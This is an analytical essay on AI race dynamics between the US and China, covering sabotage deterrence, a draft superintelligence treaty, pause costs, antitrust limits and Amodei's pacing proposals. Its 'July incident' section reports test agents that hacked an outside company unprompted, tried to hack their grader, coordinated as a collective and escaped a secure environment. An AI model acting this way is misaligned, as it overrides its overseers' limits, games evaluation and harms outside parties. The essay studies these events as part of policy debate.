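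That conclusion depends on how likely the dangers are. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control and argue that any "non-negligible" chance of the three dangers is enough. In the worked example, however, a 10% risk of catastrophe with an *e* of 0.6 still gives a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is stronger if the risks are combined. If there is also a separate 25% chance of a ruinous war, *q* is about 0.33, just enough for a stag hunt.

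They also need leaders who understand superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they see clear evidence, which would make a preventive war less likely. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a government that dismisses superintelligence is not racing to build it. But a Chinese company could still build it for commercial reasons, and an American president might race to prevent that.

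Finally, their critique applies only to a race for superintelligence. It does not refute people who want a general lead in AI and expect its military benefits to arrive gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence, although a company that uses AI to build better AI may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

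Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect rivals to attack a project that could dominate them, and they want to use that expectation to prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt and Wang have both argued for American leadership in AI, but here they reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The three reason that a state has grounds to stop a rival's project whether or not it would work. If it worked, the state would be at the rival's mercy, and if the rival lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.

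*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which no state tries to build superintelligence because each expects others to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's laboratories. Hackers or insiders could then covertly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet virus attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might not notice. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would give only partial protection, since hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage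 it, and it would take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM is already the default.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence through the threat of sabotage to remain stable without effort. They say states should make clear in advance what they would do at each step, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. States should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They argue that a credible threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

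To deter a country from racing, sabotage would have to do more than stop its project. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a country that races alone has an even chance of being stopped and returned to the payoff it started with, 0.70. Its expected payoff is still 0.80, so it has reason to race. To deter it, the attack must also destroy something worth at least 0.2 to the country, such as chips that take years to replace. But the more an attack destroys, the more likely the victim is to retaliate.

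Critics doubt that states could or would carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But it adds that a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

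A state must also know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. A state might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake a routine training run for a breakthrough and start a needless war. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff is stable only if each side can monitor and sabotage the other's AI development well enough.

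Better protection against hacking could make deterrence more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say deterrence has one advantage over racing: it slows both sides. But they warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking, missiles will be the only threat left. Companies are improving their security partly to stop Chinese theft, so the same security that protects the American lead also removes the least dangerous forms of sabotage.

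Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. If so, sabotage is likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments should prepare for it. That is a good reason to agree on limits to escalation, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would prevent a race. A leader who thinks his country can finish first may gamble that sabotage will fail or come too late.

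### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two countries as players, but companies build the AI. Rivalry between American companies may resemble the same dilemma, but the government can remedy it by requiring testing and fining any company that skips it, so that no company loses ground by being careful. No authority can impose such rules on the United States and China. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though not very optimistic about either.

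Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, which rewards short-term decisions. A president who slows AI may lose votes for it at the next election. The disaster he prevents would have happened under a successor, and nobody would see that he had prevented it.

The models also tend to assume that the race ends as soon as somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. If progress is gradual and knowledge spreads quickly, second place is worth more, so *e* is lower and there is less reason to race. But gradual progress may give developers time to notice and repair faults, which lowers *q* and makes racing less risky. In a longer race, the losing country may also carry on and lose control of its own AI after the winner has succeeded safely, a danger that Roussel and colleagues leave for later work.

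Errors of perception may matter most, because one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to start a race that the other does not want. The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks the same way. Suppose instead that the United States believes the numbers in the first column of the worked example and China believes those in the middle one. The United States will race whatever China does. China would like both to slow down, but it races because it expects the United States to.

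Even governments that want only to protect themselves can end up in a race that leaves everyone worse off. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe. AI makes the dilemma worse because a data centre used to design medicines can also train a military model, and because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two states could both enter a war expecting to win, and that one might not know hackers had already compromised its systems.

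A country can also try to make the outcome of the race matter less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its defences against an adversary's AI instead of trying to win the race or restrict progress. If the defences worked, a Chinese lead would do less harm, so *e* and the temptation to race would both fall, even if neither side trusted the other. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing against a country that slows down is no longer worthwhile once *e* is below 0.2. But the strategy includes new ways to counter an adversary's forces, and China might see those as preparations to attack.

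## What do advocates of a pause or treaty propose, and how do they answer the fear of authoritarian states?

On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition has no time limit, unlike the pause of at least six months that the institute's 2023 letter requested.

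The signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Hardin (2026) also lists, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. The number of signatories has since passed 71,000.

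The statement lists national security among its concerns but names no rival state. It does not specify who would impose the prohibition or what would happen if a country refused. This vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text, but it leaves the second condition unclear. A one-party state has no free election in which the public could show its consent, and the consent of Americans alone would not bind China.

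One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but the second would keep superintelligence illegal if the public did not want it, even if scientists considered it safe.

### A treaty on paper

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to show how such a prohibition could work. Any country could join, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Taiwan, which has the main chip factories, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

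The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer could use only methods on an approved list and would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ would stop developers from heavily retraining existing models.

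DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. Under these limits, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could build a general-purpose successor on the same scale.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would be of little use for cheating because it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap the number made each year.

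A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. They would therefore ban research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread across many small sites. Member states could not fund, publish or teach it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop progress.

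### Enforcement and withdrawal

Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which is meant to give them a reason to join. If one of them began to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

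The same measures could be used against a member that cheats or a country that has left. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. These withdrawal terms are stricter than those of earlier arms treaties because Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. They think the world could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence.

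The system is most plausible against a small country. The United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil, because the council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspicious site. The other could still rely on its spies, and the draft lets any member act on "credible evidence" before the council reviews the case. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore depend on threats of sabotage or attack, which critics of deterrence doubt either would carry out against a nuclear power.

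### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they also sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then tell each other in confidence about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. After some experience sharing information, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only after that, and the two countries would use the extra time it gave them to prepare for superintelligence.

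Arms control has usually been gradual, but a gradual approach conflicts with Scher and colleagues' own argument against waiting. They wrote that a ban on training is enough only while existing models cannot do much AI research themselves. Once models can, inspectors must also control what people use them for, which is harder and more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought models had not clearly reached this point. A year later, by Amodei's account, recursive self-improvement was beginning. The draft would probably need stricter controls on the use of existing models now than when they wrote it.

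They expect that the halt might last for decades. They suggest that governments might want to see years of success in solving alignment problems before lifting it, and might want a single, globally monitored project to do further development.

### Giving up the lead

The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement.

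Advocates of a halt acknowledge that a government could misuse central control of chips, supervision of training and the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Advocates argue that a halt would give societies time to decide who should govern the technology, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control could limit abuse in the meantime.

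This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears a powerful company, but a weaker one to someone who fears the Chinese government. The draft's terms support a stronger reply, which is that if the agreement held, the Chinese Communist Party would never get the AI that Anthropic fears could replace its police and soldiers. The party would keep the surveillance tools it already has, but an American lead in AI would not take those away either.

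But the agreement would give China a veto over AI development in the United States. Chinese inspectors could refuse any American training run above 10²² operations, and Beijing could block any loosening of the limits even after scientists had declared it safe. The United States could escape only by giving up its chips. The United States would have the same power over China, but a government that was behind when the freeze began would have less reason to end it.

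Scher and colleagues fear that nobody can control a superintelligence. If they are right, the lead given up under their proposed deal is worth little. A reader who thinks control is likely has more reason to want to keep that lead.

### Slowing down in public

The AI Futures Project has a different answer to the fear of a single dominant power. In Plan A, the scenario it recommends, governments make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the major powers deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' chips if the deal broke down. No country could then gain a secret lead, and any open lead would be small.

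Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together so that each could take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Development would continue, but more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even with the slowdown.

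The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid researchers to publish better training methods, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have everyone publish them. Openness makes it harder for a government to hide a breakthrough and easier for outsiders to find safety problems. But it also gives the newest methods to anyone with hidden chips, which makes good control of chips more important.

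To supporters of the contest framing, Plan A is a larger concession than a freeze, because Chinese companies would receive American methods as part of the deal. If the deal later collapsed, the race would restart with the two sides much closer together. The AI Futures Project calls its proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, asks in return, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whether a politician who would "gut safety regulation to compete with China" has any vision of where that ends.

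### What does a year of delay cost?

Even a pause that every country obeyed would delay any benefits of safe superintelligence, including cures for diseases. Carlsmith tries to estimate how much a pause would have to reduce the risk from AI to justify that delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future. If safe superintelligence would prevent both these deaths and such a catastrophe, a further year of delay is worth it when it cuts the risk from AI by more than roughly 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, or roughly 1 percentage point for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

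If the first year of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, the delay is worth it on either view, but a tenth year that lowers the chance only from 2% to 1.95% is not. The case for continuing a pause therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling, and Carlsmith thinks it would fall fast enough to justify at least a few years of delay. In 2026 Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive now, reached the similar but stricter conclusion that a pause should last a few years at most.

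This reasoning conflicts with the October statement, whose demand for broad scientific consensus could keep the prohibition in force long after further delay had stopped doing more good than harm. Carlsmith warns against very high absolute standards for this reason. Campaigners can answer that nobody can measure the risk to within a tenth of a percentage point, and that lifting the prohibition too early would be a permanent mistake. They are right that the risk is hard to measure, but the same difficulty makes it hard to show that another decade of waiting would help.

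Carlsmith also worries that a badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. It could also let better chips and methods accumulate, so that AI would advance suddenly when the restrictions ended and society would have no time to adapt.

### The danger of a global authority

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that whoever ran a body controlling the world's AI chips would hold enormous power and might create a permanent authoritarian society, and that this danger is especially great at a time when democracies are weakening.

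Carlsmith shares much of this concern, but not about every kind of restraint. Within a country, a regulator can approve or forbid AI models without building any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. No such neutral regulator exists between rival states. Governments might therefore merge their efforts into a single AI project, or let one country enforce the rules through overwhelming military power. The second possibility particularly worries Carlsmith, even if the dominant power is a coalition of democracies. His objection therefore also applies to plans to win the race first and impose safety rules afterwards.

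A common reply is that the world has controlled dangerous technology before. A commenter on an older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, noted that governments had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. This shows that inspections need not lead to world government. But partial containment would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. The nuclear precedent is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because preventing even a single failure would take much more intrusive controls than those used for nuclear weapons.

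The draft agreement contains some protection against a single tyrant. Its technical body would not build AI, and the United States and China could each stop it from acting. The more likely abuse is that the two countries would use the system to dominate all the others. Only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, so Brazil or India would have to follow rules they could not change unless the United States and China let them join the Council.

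Policing research on algorithms would require the most dangerous powers. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but a few researchers with a new algorithm are much harder to find. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody, anywhere, was secretly improving algorithms would be far more frightening than controls on chips. He would rather concentrate on chips and accept that the restraint may not last.

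### Would only the honest slow down?

Long before he worked on Plan A, Alexander listed reasons to dislike slowing AI. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, one was that campaigners would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would reach advanced AI first. *AI pause will likely backfire* added that a pause could drive research underground and into countries with looser rules. It would also leave safety researchers testing their ideas on weak models, from which they might learn little about stronger ones.

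A treaty would avoid the first problem only if the reckless obeyed it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention that banned such weapons, which had no effective way to check compliance. Advocates reply that AI is easier to police than biological weapons, because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues also count on whistleblowers, who might themselves fear what their government was building.

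Carlsmith calculates how long control of chips alone might hold, using an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If everyone else stopped and a secret project kept improving its methods at that rate, it could match the paused leader in a little over two years with 10% of the leader's computing power, or in about four and a half years with 1%. Secrecy would probably slow progress, although AI that does its own research could speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

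So the defence against cheating is good enough for a pause of a few years, but Scher and colleagues may need a longer one. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Carlsmith expects AI models to do much of the safety research and hopes the early years would bring most of the benefit. They disagree about how long a pause must last largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether AI can help solve it.

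### Before China agrees

Advocates also disagree about whether the United States should stop first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that even a deal with China would gain only a couple of years unless other countries also complied. They conclude that an effective halt must cover every country.

The AI Futures Project would nevertheless begin with a pause. Lifland (2026) set out the group's order of preference in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei again rejected a pause. Development should pause as soon as possible to "buy time and signal seriousness to China", and the United States should then try very hard to negotiate a deal. The deal could be either Plan A or the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which Lifland calls Plan S. Development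 should resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It should then proceed as slowly as possible without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down as well.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could provide, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei's plan depends much less on such an agreement. But Lifland's last resort is also a race, in which he, like Amodei, would want the United States to stay ahead while taking as much care as its lead allowed.

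A US pause to allow for talks could help if China is willing to slow down but doubts that the United States would. Carlsmith argues that when each side would hold back if the other did, assuming that the other will race can cause the race, and a pause that sacrifices progress is more convincing than a speech. But each month of talks also gives Chinese companies time to catch up. Beijing could gain by drawing out the talks even if it never intended to agree, and the United States would return to the race with less time for safety work than before.

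Carlsmith sees some value in acting alone. A company or country that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, which he calls "burning a lead". One that drops out of the race can still do safety research for everyone, and neither step requires a powerful international body. But burning a lead provides only as much time as the lead itself, and dropping out leaves the most dangerous decisions to whoever continues.

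## Can a country keep its lead and slow down too?

The size of a country's lead limits how long it can slow AI development alone without falling behind. In 2026 the leaders of the American AI industry began to discuss using the country's lead to slow down, and Amodei proposed a way to do so that he thought would keep the United States ahead. Whether his proposal would work depends on how fast Chinese companies would catch up and how much time the safety work needs.

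### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it emerged only after the break-in that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board.

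Amodei wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast is a guess based on real behaviour, and he acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

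OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September. Six days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

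### What the employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", the statement by employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July, about a week after the attack became public, and eventually drew 1,324 signatures. The signatories said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked only for tools for slowing down, and did not specify what should trigger a slowdown or mention extinction.

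Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks these omissions were deliberate and wise. He argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they allowed people who disagree about the size of the danger to sign the same letter. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought having no plan for one would be negligent.

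Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the same vagueness. The signatories wrote about buying time to "address emerging risks". A reader could take that to mean models that break out of test environments, but some signatories meant the end of humanity. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, was sceptical for the opposite reason. It thought the statement had revived the 2023 fears about an out-of-control AGI.

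By a rough count on the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These small minorities included Amodei, Pachocki and several other research leaders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed it in *STATEMENT* and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which went well beyond what the employees had requested.

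At the same time, Anthropic was arguing that AI is a contest with authoritarian states. More than 100 companies had just signed an open letter on open-weight models, and Anthropic published its own position instead of joining them. Willison noted that Amodei used the statement to warn again that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones, and to demand a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

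### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that research into the risks was no longer keeping up with capabilities, so companies had to slow capability development. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers used the time to improve alignment.

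Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order if necessary. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. These evaluators would study the training process as well as the finished models, report incidents, and check that the company kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. In November Amodei restated this last step as talks with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

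Amodei claimed that developers could coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. The commercial claim is plausible, because if all the American companies slow down equally, none loses ground to another. But an agreement among companies in democracies does not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The United States would keep its lead only if the slowdown were shorter than the lead, or if China slowed down too.

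### The antitrust problem

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs cited the exchange of 12 September as their main evidence and traced the alleged deal back to the employees' statement in July.

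In June, Anthropic's in-house institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification. The classic example is a deal among competitors to limit output, which a joint pause could closely resemble.

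Even a court that agreed to weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more generously because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

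The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a slowdown. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and every company building something similar must pause. If each company decides for itself to do this, there is little risk because there is no agreement. The risk is greater if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, since one company's failed test can still reduce another's output. A formal pact among the companies is riskiest, because the features that would make it effective, such as duties to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

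On this reasoning the September lawsuit looks weak. Executives who agree in public that the industry should slow down have not obviously agreed on any terms. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. OpenAI could pause training without any competitor's agreement, and Fortune reported a week after the suit that it was doing so for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

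But Amodei's second step requires companies to coordinate, and he had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman did not think the companies needed to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would protect companies in the same way if Congress passed it to carry out a treaty. American companies may therefore find it legally easier to slow down under a deal between Washington and Beijing than under one they make among themselves.

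### The November proposals

Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November, relied on legislation and on measures Anthropic could take alone, neither of which raises the antitrust problem. He wanted Congress to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Congress would also mandate embedded evaluators and testing by the government or organisations it licenses. The government could block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release, under a procedure designed to prevent arbitrary decisions. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

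The newest element was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies have long used AI for small parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human help or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and which no company should allow. To draw a line between the two, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

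Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and their price had since fallen below the initial $83. Amodei replied that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and that Anthropic might extend its wait.

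Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if its safeguards were not ready. Staff who moved to security work in the meantime found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. The number does not show how serious those problems were, but the work shows one way a developer can use extra time.

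Amodei still rejected a pause. He cited his fear of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can build it safely, though he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His position is less open to a halt than the institute's June essay, which made a halt conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together. Amodei now appears to think that condition cannot be met.

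Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. People who want a longer slowdown were more receptive. Lifland of the AI Futures Project supported most of the proposed rules, and Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability.

### What would a waiting period do?

Under a waiting period, AI development would continue, but the models helping with it would always be at least two or three months old. The evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would have without it. A waiting period would reduce that speedup but not eliminate it.

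According to AI Futures Project estimates published by Lifland, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout this period of rapid progress, it would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the training run starts later but probably produces a better model.

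These are median results from the project's own forecasting model, and the uncertainty around them is large. They also rest on the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the rule, which is Amodei's main speed limit, would supply less than six months of the extra year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from other measures, such as the government's power to block a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities.

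Enforcing the wait would also require an auditor to examine what a model was doing inside a company and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after the employees' statement, judged that auditors could do this after some trial and error. It suggested a wait of about nine months, several times as long as Amodei's.

The same proposal includes a method that does not require judging what each model is doing. The government could require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To discourage companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, the rule would make them publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions, so that competitors would share the benefit of any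 discoveries. Companies could still earn money under this rule, and raising the customers' share to 100% would create a pause.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep working at their usual speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up in six months. If the Americans work at half speed, the lead lasts for a year, but they make six months' progress in that year, so they again gain six months for safety work. At any reduced speed, a six-month lead gives them six extra months in total, and then the lead is gone.

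However, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models. The AI Futures Project estimated that the American lead was four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. On those estimates, Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. If it fell to half, the United States could halt for two months for each month of its lead before China caught up.

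| American lead when the slowdown starts | Delay it buys if China keeps its speed | Delay it buys if China's speed halves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (about the gap in public general-purpose models) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months (middle of the AI Futures Project's range) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months (least that Anthropic hoped for in May) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 24 months (most that Anthropic hoped for in May) | 24 months | 48 months |

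A three-month lead is too short for the extra year Amodei wants, even if China slows down by half. A six-month lead is long enough for one extra year, but only if China slows down by half. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted to secure with export controls and action against distillation would be long enough for one or two extra years even if China did not slow down. Pacing and chip controls therefore belong together in Amodei's plan, because on current estimates the United States' lead is barely long enough for the slowdown he wants.

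The table shows the most time a country could gain, because it assumes the United States uses up its whole lead and ends up level with China. If the United States insisted on staying three months ahead, it would gain only half as much time from a six-month lead.

A waiting period on its own would use up less of the American lead. If it delayed American companies by five months and Chinese companies slowed down correspondingly, China would gain about two and a half months, which is most of a three-month lead but less than half of a six-month one.

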